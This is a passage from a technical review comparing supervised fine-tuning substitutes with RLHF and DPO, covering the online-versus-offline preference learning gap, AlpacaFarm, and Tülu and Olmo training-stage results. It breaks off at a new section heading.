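*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces CADFT, a method that reduces the weight of demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability overall. CADFT computes the average loss per token for each demonstration and compares it with the rest of the batch. Demonstrations with a loss at or below the average keep their full weight. The weight falls to 0.37 at one standard deviation above the average and to 0.14 at two. Late in training, CADFT may also replace a few of the most persistently unlikely demonstrations with answers generated by the model.

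Zhou, Sheng and colleagues report that CADFT beat DFT on every model they tried, scoring 41.4% against 37.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 65.2% against 62.3% with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a set of programming languages. Two problems make these figures less dependable. The SFT and DFT scores are identical to those of Wu and colleagues to the last decimal, so the team probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Some of CADFT's reported averages also don't match the individual benchmark scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the five scores average 36.7%, but the reported average is 33.4%.

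The CADFT paper reports no test of factual knowledge, where DFT is weakest, and the method would probably make that weakness worse. It gives less weight to whole examples that contain unfamiliar material, and its rewriting step does not check whether the replacement is correct. A model that was sure the cannonball bounces off could replace the right answer with the magnet answer.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He et al., 2026) gives hard examples more weight. Before each update, the model attempts the problem twice and a checker marks the attempts. The method then multiplies the SFT loss on the demonstrated solution by $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that were right, so the weight is 1, 0.5 or 0. This weight is the advantage a correct solution would have in reinforcement learning. Because the model trains only on demonstrated solutions, it can learn from problems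 it always gets wrong, unlike with GRPO.

Three Qwen3 base models were trained on 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. The AIME column gives the share of the 30 problems that each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | SFT | 24.2% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
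| 0.6B | Self-weighted | 24.2% | 20.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.6B | GRPO | 36.2% | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| 1.7B | SFT | 52.2% | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| 1.7B | Self-weighted | 57.4% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.7B | GRPO | 59.4% | 28.8% | 23.3% |
| 4B | SFT | 76.4% | 27.3% | 26.7% |
| 4B | Self-weighted | 79.0% | 32.3% | 36.7% |
| 4B | GRPO | 71.4% | 30.3% | 20.0% |

Self-weighting matched or beat SFT in every comparison in the table, but GRPO was clearly better on the smallest model. On the largest model, GRPO barely raised the MATH-500 score above the untuned model's 69.6%, while both supervised methods learned from the larger model's solutions. Wen and colleagues do not present their method as a general replacement for reinforcement learning. It needs a checker that returns yes or no, and they have not tested it on open-ended answers.

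Self-weighting and DFT can be compatible. A hard problem can have a solution in which most tokens are easy to predict, so a developer could give the problem more weight and still skip its least predictable tokens. Self-weighting and CADFT, however, conflict directly whenever the model fails on the same demonstrations to which it assigns low probability.

### The missing evidence on preference

Nearly all these results come from mathematics, with some from code and multiple-choice tests. Wu and colleagues trained models on highly rated answers from UltraFeedback but tested them on programming. DFT raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 62.2% to 67.7% on HumanEval, a standard coding test, while SFT lowered it to 54.9%. It is unknown whether people would have preferred the DFT model's answers on ordinary questions.

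The gains may not carry over beyond mathematics. In mathematics, a loss that pushes the model towards its single most likely continuation does little harm, because the answer is either right or wrong. People who ask for advice or a story may care about the less predictable words. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared the two losses on general instructions with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as judge. SFT scored higher for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, but the $-p$ loss did better relative to SFT as the models grew, and scored higher on the larger ones. Both losses were used for supervised training, so the comparison does not show how either would fare against RLHF.

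Zhu, Xie and colleagues ran the experiment closest to RLHF. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the preferred answers from UltraFeedback with SFT or PSFT, then continued with DPO. The figures are win rates judged by a model, and those for AlpacaEval 2 are adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2% | 17.9% |
| PSFT | 11.8% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.0% | 26.5% |
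| PSFT, then DPO | 23.3% | 36.4% |

On its own, PSFT was no better than SFT on one benchmark and clearly worse on the other. It outperformed SFT only after the model had also trained on preference pairs, which a better loss on demonstrations was supposed to make unnecessary.

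## The view that reinforcement learning adds something imitation lacks

PSFT led to better results only when DPO followed it, so preference data seem to contain something that a better loss on demonstrations cannot supply. That does not explain why reinforcement learning is needed. In RLHF, all the information about human preferences comes from a fixed set of comparisons. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on those comparisons can add information about what people want, and fitting a reward model may lose some. Training the policy directly on the comparisons should therefore work at least as well. In practice, online training usually does better, and Swamy and colleagues tried to find out why.

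### When RLHF reduces to maximum likelihood

Under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model provably makes no difference to the final policy. Any policy can serve as a reward model if its log-probability for an answer is used as the score. Suppose the available reward models are exactly those that policies define in this way. In offline training, the developer looks for the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons. In RLHF, the developer looks for the reward model that best fits them, and then for the policy that earns the most reward while staying as random as possible. The offline search and the reward model search cover the same functions and use the same measure of fit, so they find the same function. Reinforcement learning then only turns that function back into a policy.

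Suppose people prefer the bursting pumpkin to the hedge 73% of the time. The best reward model gives the bursting answer a lead of one point, and with $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the best policy for that reward gives it a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or 0.73. Fitting the policy directly means solving

$$\sigma\big(\log\pi(\text{bursts})-\log\pi(\text{hedges})\big)=0.73$$

and the solution is again 0.73. A further theorem gives the same result for RLHF and DPO with a reference model, as long as the ideal policy is among those the developer can train.

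### The same optimiser, online and offline

To see where the theory fails, the team trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on about 93,000 prompts with human comparisons. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT checkpoint and adding a single linear layer. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new preference pair. They ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings and number of steps, so only the training pairs differed. Because they sampled all the summaries before this training began, it is a much milder form of online training than PPO.

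With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training across three random seeds. The gap stayed about the same with fewer comparisons. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

### Five explanations

A model may learn more from feedback on its own answers. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came to this view in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after testing several alternative explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and that one could in principle compute the best policy for that reward without sampling. This proves that fresh samples contain no new information about preferences, but they may still be useful to an actual training run, which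 never computes the best policy exactly.

Offline methods may also fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. But in earlier work, adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO did not close the whole gap. SimPO, an offline method with no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks. In the Pythia experiment, both versions used the same kind of penalty.

Online training might be an easier optimisation problem, though the optimiser cannot be the reason, since both versions used DPO. Redundant examples might also make a solution easier to find, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. But nearly tripling the online data by adding prompts barely changed the win rate.

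The fourth explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test it, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. An online round after offline DPO still helped, but online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. They had expected this, since both methods were now training on the SFT model's summaries and differed mainly in the source of the labels. But the first online round lost its advantage once the offline pairs came from the starting model, which is good evidence for the explanation they had rejected on theoretical grounds. Tang and colleagues similarly report that the reliable way to improve offline training was to generate the pairs with a model close to the starting policy.

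Finally, reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. The team compared an ordinary reward model with one that uses a policy's log-probabilities as scores and with the reward implied by DPO. The ordinary model was the most accurate and DPO's implied reward the least, and their success at best-of-$n$ selection followed the same order as $n$ grew. But the accuracy test used familiar data, so the ordinary model's better generalisation to new answers may follow from an advantage it already has on familiar ones. Generalisation does not explain that advantage.

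### Judging as easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation. Judging a summary may be easier than writing one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving it. If so, a fairly simple function can tell good summaries from bad, and even large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns such a function as its reward model. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple reward model, while offline DPO searches all policies. The team proves that offline training restricted to this smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF, provided the set of available policies is rich enough. The only known way to impose the restriction is to train a reward model first.

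DPO might seem to get the same benefit for free, because its equations convert rewards into policies and back. But the conversion is much harder in one direction. To choose a token $a$ after the text $s$, the best policy needs the value

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y}\exp r(y)$$

where the sum runs over every complete answer $y$ that begins with $s$ and then $a$. Going from reward to policy requires all these sums. Going from policy to reward requires only logarithms. When DPO fits a policy to comparisons, it has to learn the results of those sums from the comparisons alone.

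The team tried to refute this explanation and failed. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is simple. They then looked for tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO added only about one point. In another test they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A perfect reward model for this task would need to store the human summary for every post, and a policy with that information could copy it. An online round added nothing in this test. Another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached a ceiling.

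Both results fit the hypothesis, but also its rivals. In a two-word summary, one mistake has almost no chance to lead to another, and a dataset can cover the possible two-word summaries far more easily than the long ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summary and was probably a poor judge, and no theory predicts that a poor judge will help. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with unlimited data. The team saw no sign of this, and suggests that summarisation would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

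### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can judge answers well without writing them well. This challenges part of the explanation above, because if a policy judged badly due to also having to learn to write, a policy that judges well should write well. A policy can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta=5$, the policy may still write one only 148 times in a billion.

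They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as in DPO, told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but it generated no valid routes.

Razin and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to exact wording. An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. A policy's score depends on the individual tokens, so training it to favour one answer can lower its score for a paraphrase. They trained both kinds of model to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of these, the ordinary reward models were right every time and the policies about 2% of the time.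 With real preference data, policies were also less accurate than reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but equally or more accurate when the subject changed.

This removes one argument for the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, because reward models can be more accurate for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of writing. It does not refute their main claim. The Hamiltonian experiment is an extreme case of offline training that achieves its own objective without improving what the model writes. Tang and colleagues found the same in ordinary preference data, where a policy's accuracy at judging pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its answers.

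Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) support the hypothesis in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, using a constructed task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of an answer. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k=5$, these are about $35/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, leaving out constants. DPO does worse because rewriting the reward in terms of the policy hides how few features matter. This is a precise version of the claim that a simple judge needs less data, though they designed the task to show this.

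Shi and colleagues also show that DPO can have the advantage. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but no available policy can match the ideal one. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if an available policy can match the ideal one but the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Using a small reward model is therefore risky when judging outputs is not simple.

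*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), focuses on the reference model instead. If the reference model hedges 90% of the time, the bursting answer scores one point higher and $\beta=0.5$, then the ideal RLHF policy still hedges 55% of the time. Yang and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO pursue different objectives in such cases, and that DPO can lower its loss while still favouring the worse answer. But with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at the same policy. Their result is more convincing as a warning that weak reference models limit both methods.

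Whether judging is easier than writing also varies from task to task. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) defines the gap as the average improvement from letting a judge choose between two of the policy's answers:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the answers and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the answers differ by 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge is right 75% of the time, choosing adds 0.1 to the average quality. This gain disappears when all the policy's answers are equally good or when the judge does no better than chance, and both can happen during training.

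*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a case with little gap to exploit. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to judge its own answers had only limited success, and using it as the reward model did not improve the policy. On factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap, but only at a certain stage of the model's exposure to the facts. Summarisation, where even a small judge was good enough, may be an unusually favourable case.

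### Coverage of the dataset

A different account concerns answers missing from the dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if the reference model gives reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might produce. RLHF needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because it samples from the policy and penalizes any drift it finds, whereas DPO measures drift only on the answers in its dataset.

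The counterexample has three possible answers, of which the reference model gives only two. DPO's implied reward for those two is too low by a small amount $e$. The policy therefore gives each of them $\exp(-e/\beta)$ times its ideal probability, and the rest of the probability goes to the third answer. With $e=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the third answer gets 63%, even if it is nonsense. The DPO loss does not penalize this. In RLHF, the policy would soon generate the third answer during training and incur a very large KL penalty.

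To improve DPO, Song and colleagues developed HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. No judge scored the fresh samples during training, so the improvement cannot be due to judging being easier than writing. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in earlier work, so coverage is probably not the whole explanation.

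Tang and colleagues tested coverage directly by saving all the pairs from an online run, shuffling them and training a new model on them offline. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. Shuffled, they gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on three of four datasets, although they covered the same answers. On the fourth, a set of chatbot comparisons, they came much closer to online performance. Light shuffling did no harm. The timing of the data therefore seems to matter as well as its range, and a model learns best from answers close to those it currently gives.

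This also counts against Swamy and colleagues' account, at least as a complete explanation. A separately trained judge labeled the shuffled pairs, so the new model had the benefit of that judge's simplicity and still fell behind.

The three-answer counterexample doesn't apply to SFT, because SFT's loss rises whenever probability moves from the demonstrations to an answer outside the data. SFT has the opposite weakness, because its loss doesn't reward good answers that are missing from the data.

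### Recovery from the model's own errors

SFT gives a model no practice in continuing its own text, which is the problem that motivated adversarial imitation learning. The harm grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token, and every token after an error is also bad. A 100-token answer then contains about 5 bad tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer about 368. If the model recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be 0.1 and 1. Training on its own text gives a model the chance to learn to recover.

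Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which cannot delete a token once they have written it. Their objection is fair for summaries of at most 53 tokens, like those in their experiment, but weaker for models that reason at length, because these can write that a step was wrong and try again. The s1 model scored higher when its developers made it continue after the word "Wait".

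On both accounts, online training should help most on long, multi-step tasks. Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap there because writing becomes harder relative to judging. A larger gap on long tasks would therefore not show which account is right.

### Learning from bad answers

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates two factors that other comparisons tend to combine. One is sampling new answers from the model during training, and the other is what the paper calls a negative gradient, an update that directly lowers the probability of a bad answer.

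One study used artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on an answer's length, which let the researchers control how far the best answers lay from what the model usually wrote. When the reward favoured answers of average length, around 203 tokens, SFT on the preferred answers did as well as DPO, and sampling new answers more often made little difference. When it favoured the shortest possible answers, DPO did much better than SFT, and frequent sampling helped PPO. DPO on fresh samples did best. On real preference data, DPO also improved its models far more than SFT on the preferred answers did.

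In these experiments, SFT raised the probability of the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, although it trained only on the preferred ones. The two answers in a pair usually have much in common, and a loss that only raises probabilities cannot separate them. DPO does separate them, but it can make both less probable, and the freed probability then goes to answers outside the dataset, which may be good or bad.

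Tajwar and colleagues link both ingredients to minimising the reverse KL divergence, which lets a policy concentrate quickly on a few good answers. They prove that methods such as RAFT, which apply a supervised loss to fresh samples, also minimise a form of this divergence.

Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that plain SFT should be enough when the model already gives the best answers fairly often. This condition is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis claims about pretrained models. But they note that preference labels tend to favour answers much longer than the ones people write, so the best-scoring answers are often not the ones a model trained on demonstrations would give.

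### Where the substitutes fall

Each account identifies a different ingredient, and the substitutes combine them in different ways.

| Method | Fresh samples from the policy | Separate judge | Lowers the probability of bad answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, DFT | No | No | No |
| VAR | No | Yes | No |
| DPO | No | No | Yes |
| SPIN | Yes, each round | No | Yes, but treats all the model's own answers as bad |
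| RAFT, ReST, SuperHF | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online DPO, PPO, GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Pythia experiment compares online DPO with DPO, so both versions learned from bad answers, and neither was plain SFT. It is evidence for combining fresh samples with a judge, which RAFT, ReST and SuperHF also do. Most of the case for reinforcement learning is therefore a case against training on a fixed dataset and does not apply to methods that sample and filter. Only the argument about learning from bad answers applies to them, and RAFT++ and GRPO differed by less than a point when compared on mathematics.

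This objection applies more strongly to VAR, because its judge never scores new answers. SPIN generates new answers but has no judge to score them, and in its linear form they do not change the average update.

Fresh sampling can use only what the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) says of online preference methods. Neither RAFT nor PPO can reinforce a Hamiltonian cycle that the model never writes, whereas a single demonstration can show the model one.

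### Experiments that could separate the ingredients

Swamy and colleagues changed the samples and the source of the labels at the same time in their main experiment. A few more training runs could separate the effects of the two changes. All the runs would start from the same SFT model and use the same number of human judgements.

Training with the SFT loss on only the best of the 25 summaries would show how much the worst ones contribute. If the model kept most of the 10 to 12 points, filtering would be an adequate substitute on this task. Relabeling the original offline summaries with the reward model would test whether the reward model helps without fresh samples. If a simple reward model works by narrowing the search, its labels should help even on old data.

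The value of training a reward model first depends on how much more a model can then learn from a limited number of human judgements. A direct test would compare two groups of models, using the same number of human comparisons for each. The first group would train on fresh pairs labelled by people. The second would train on many more fresh pairs, labelled by a reward model that had learned from its share of the human comparisons. If the second group did no better, the reward model would add nothing beyond what the human labels could do directly.

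Experiments also need to vary answer length and difficulty of judging separately, since the two-word test changed both. The most informative case would be long answers that are as hard to judge as to write. If online training still helped in that case, with a judge of known accuracy, then recovery from errors or better coverage would more likely be the cause. If it did not help, the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour would have passed a much harder test than those they ran.

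## Whether the substitutes match RLHF on human preference

Most published comparisons between a substitute and RLHF come from the people who invented the substitute. A fairer test would give several existing methods the same pretrained model, prompts and feedback, then have people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Few studies come close to this, and the broadest is from 2023.

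### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 machine-generated demonstrations from the Alpaca dataset. They sampled pairs of answers from this SFT model to another 10,000 instructions and paid crowd workers about $3,000 to pick the better answer in each pair. Every method then started from the same SFT model and learned from the same choices. The team also built a cheap simulation in which 13 differently prompted language models picked the better answer, and they flipped a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate human inconsistency.

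Expert iteration in this study is one round of using a reward model to filter answers to new instructions. This version of Quark trains only on the highest-scoring group of answers, and conditioning uses a single good or bad label. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's answer to one from OpenAI's DaVinci003, over 805 instructions. Both the training feedback and the final judgements came from people in the first column and from the simulation in the second.

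| Method | Human feedback and judges | Simulated feedback and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | – | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (the starting point) | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Quark | – | 35.6% |
| Conditioning on a label | – | 32.4% |

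Each model's win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. With human judges, PPO gained 10.8 points over the SFT model, while expert iteration gained 1.4, which could easily be chance. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that people would prefer the PPO model to the SFT model it started from about 61% of the time in a direct comparison. The corresponding figure for InstructGPT was 73%.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations still accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise in win rate, from 6.5% for the untuned LLaMA model to 55.1% after PPO. Another 42,000 demonstrations of the same kind did not help further, while 10,000 human choices and PPO did.

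Best-of-1024 sampling beat expert iteration by 5 points with the same kind of reward model. So the reward model could be used to select better answers, but a round of fine-tuning on those answers did not give the model most of the improvement. Dubois and colleagues suggest that this gap is why a more complex algorithm such as PPO might be worth using. However, they tested the weakest form of filtering, without the repeated sampling that RAFT and ReST use.

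More rounds may close only part of the gap. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a synthetic counting task, using the same prompts and automatic checker for both. Its hypotheses were fixed before any training. GRPO led by 10.9 points when the fine-tuning used one round of filtering, and using three rounds narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. The gap was much larger than the one between RAFT++ and GRPO in the mathematics experiments of Xiong and colleagues, but RAFT++ ran for far more rounds. The counting task has right and wrong answers, so the result is only indirect evidence of what would happen with human preferences.

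Except for DPO, the methods that trained directly on the pairs did badly. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers lowered the human win rate by more than 6 points. That is odd, because the better of two samples should on average be better than a single one. The training answers were sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and the test answers at 0.7, so perhaps the model learned to write more randomly. Dubois and colleagues conclude that learning a reward model may be important. But DPO tied with PPO in simulation without a separate reward model, which counts against this. Unlike the other direct methods, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

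The source of the feedback mattered about as much as the method. When humans judged the outputs, PPO scored 55% after training on human choices, 50% after training on choices by a single GPT-4 prompt, and 43%, no better than SFT, after training on the noisy simulated choices.

AlpacaFarm's SFT baseline was also weak by later standards. Its answers averaged 278 characters, and its demonstrations came from the Alpaca collection, which LIMA's thousand examples outperformed. A result from a 7-billion-parameter model on simple, single-turn instructions is good evidence of how the methods compared in 2023, but weaker evidence of what happens after strong SFT.

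### DPO and PPO on the same data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with a better model, the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, a version of Llama 2 trained with SFT. They trained it further with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. Results for three of the datasets are shown here. Scores are averages over automatic tests, and the instruction-following score includes AlpacaEval.

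| Preference data | Method | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFT | 44.2 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | DPO | 50.8 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | PPO | 49.7 | 55.8 | 79.4 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 46.6 | 60.0 | 93.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 47.0 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 52.8 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
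| UltraFeedback | PPO | 54.4 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.4 points. But the choice of data made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. Across the 14 datasets tested with DPO, the overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

A method can match RLHF on one group's preferences and still fail on another's. The Chatbot Arena rows come from training on the votes of volunteers, who pick the chatbot answer they like better. This training improved instruction following but cut the safety score by as much as 24 points, apparently because many volunteers prefer answers that other people would call toxic.

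Ivison and colleagues did not test filtering or weighting, so their study cannot show whether either would have matched PPO. It does suggest that PPO, like expert iteration, does not pass on everything the reward model can recognise. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one nearly doubled the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling, from 5.8 points to 10.3, but raised the PPO model's overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8.

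### Scores after each stage of open models

Since 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has published its models' scores after each stage of training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models that the institute also pretrained itself. All went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's Think models reason at length before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

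| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

Each Olmo model's SFT stage used more than two million training examples, compared with LIMA's thousand. DPO still added between 7 and 28 points, so preference training helps even after thorough SFT.

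The reinforcement learning stage helped much less on this measure and lowered the score in three of the five cases. It mostly used verifiable rewards, with a language model judging general conversation. When the Olmo team ran it about three times as long on the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the model became much better at following precise instructions, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1%, the same as after SFT. In these pipelines, the gain in preference came from an offline contrastive loss rather than from online reinforcement learning, which served other purposes.

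The DPO stage adds new data as well as a new loss, so these figures don't show which of the two helped. The Olmo team ran a controlled test on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model. For each prompt, they took a good answer from Qwen3 32B and a bad one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The SFT model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the good answers lowered the score on every benchmark and the average to 64.5, while DPO on the paired good and bad answers raised the average to 72.9.

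The Olmo team suspects that imitating the good answers made the model worse because they were weaker than the answers it had already trained on, while the contrast with much worse answers still showed it how to improve. Similarly, in AlpacaFarm, SFT on the preferred answers lowered the win rate with human judges and made no difference in simulation, where DPO raised it by 10 points. The Olmo benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, and DPO did worse than continued SFT on instruction following (75.2 against 76.0). Even so, in two very different experiments, a supervised loss on the preferred answers was a poor way to use preference pairs.

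The team assumed that the larger model's answer was better in each Qwen pair, without having anyone judge the pairs. On a development version of the Instruct model, DPO on such pairs raised the score on AlpacaEval, a measure of preference, from 23.8 to 46.1. Pairs judged by a GPT model raised it to 47.0, and using both kinds raised it to 49.8. The unjudged pairs therefore improved the score nearly as much as the judged ones. This is encouraging for SPIN's idea that useful comparisons can be made without labels, although here the losing answers came from a weak model and not from the policy.

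Developers can also raise the score substantially by changing the demonstrations. In an early experiment for the Think models, the Olmo team added up to 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation to 100,000 reasoning examples, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 19.0 to 38.5, about as large a gain as DPO gave the Instruct model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports a similar result for factual accuracy. DPO and reinforcement learning both made Olmo 3 7B more reliable in some respects, but the same pretrained model, trained with SFT alone on demonstrations adapted to what it already knew, had a higher share of supported claims than any of Olmo's own checkpoints. Later stages probably get some of their gains by fixing problems left by SFT.

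### A blind test with experts

The most relevant recent comparison by human judges is from a narrow field. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven scholars spent about a year looking for prompts that existing models handled badly. They wrote or corrected about 2,800 demonstrations and assembled 5,400 preference pairs. Experts then compared the resulting models in a blind test on 150 new prompts.

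Experts preferred the SFT model, trained on the new demonstrations, to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and preferred the baseline in 14.4%. When the team added the preference pairs, experts preferred the resulting model to the SFT model in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT model in 20.9%, a difference that is not statistically significant ($p = 0.166$). Excluding judgements with no preference, the SFT model beat the baseline 78% of the time, and the model with the preference pairs beat the SFT model 57% of the time.

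With only 150 prompts, the study could easily miss a real gain of that size. The scholars also paired their curated answers with model answers they had marked unacceptable, so the pairs may have added little to what the model had already learned about good answers from the demonstrations. The result fits the view that SFT gets most of the benefit when skilled people write the answers themselves and choose prompts because the model fails on them. AlpacaFarm's demonstrations were cheap and machine-generated, and feedback improved the model more there.

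### What developers do

Filtering was once a main method at large laboratories. Dubois and colleagues note that DaVinci003 was the only one of OpenAI's early instruction-following models to use PPO. They add that some people questioned the need for reinforcement learning because its predecessor, DaVinci002, already worked well. Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 says that the first four RLHF versions used only fine-tuning on answers that a reward model had picked, and that Meta then added PPO on top. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta dropped PPO and alternated SFT on filtered answers with DPO.

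Most later pipelines also combine methods. Ivison and colleagues name ChatGPT, Llama 3 and Claude as assistants whose developers used preference training. They avoid the term RLHF because preference training does not always involve people or reinforcement learning. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model whose training ended with SFT followed by a relative of DPO. The second stage improved the model's benchmark scores more than SFT did, raising its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems from 53 to 70, but the paper gives no measure of preference for the separate stages.

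There is no well-documented case of a leading general assistant trained by SFT alone since DaVinci002, and even that model's training probably relied on human ratings to select answers. The evidence is incomplete because few developers publish their methods. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data.

Some open reasoning models are SFT-only, including s1, OpenThinker3 and the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The Olmo team tested several of them and found that results can differ widely between the two standards for a substitute.

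| Model | Training after pretraining | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 7B | SFT | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32B | SFT | 92.6% | 26.2% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, first stage | SFT | 95.6% | 69.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, finished | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 96.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba's full process | 95.4% | 75.6% |

All five are excellent at school and competition mathematics, but two are poor at conversation. The Olmo checkpoint also had no training beyond SFT, yet it came within 7 points of Qwen 3. Its demonstrations included many ordinary conversations, with answers by DeepSeek R1. SFT alone can evidently come close to a finished assistant on this measure if the examples cover conversation and come from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

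### How preference scores mislead

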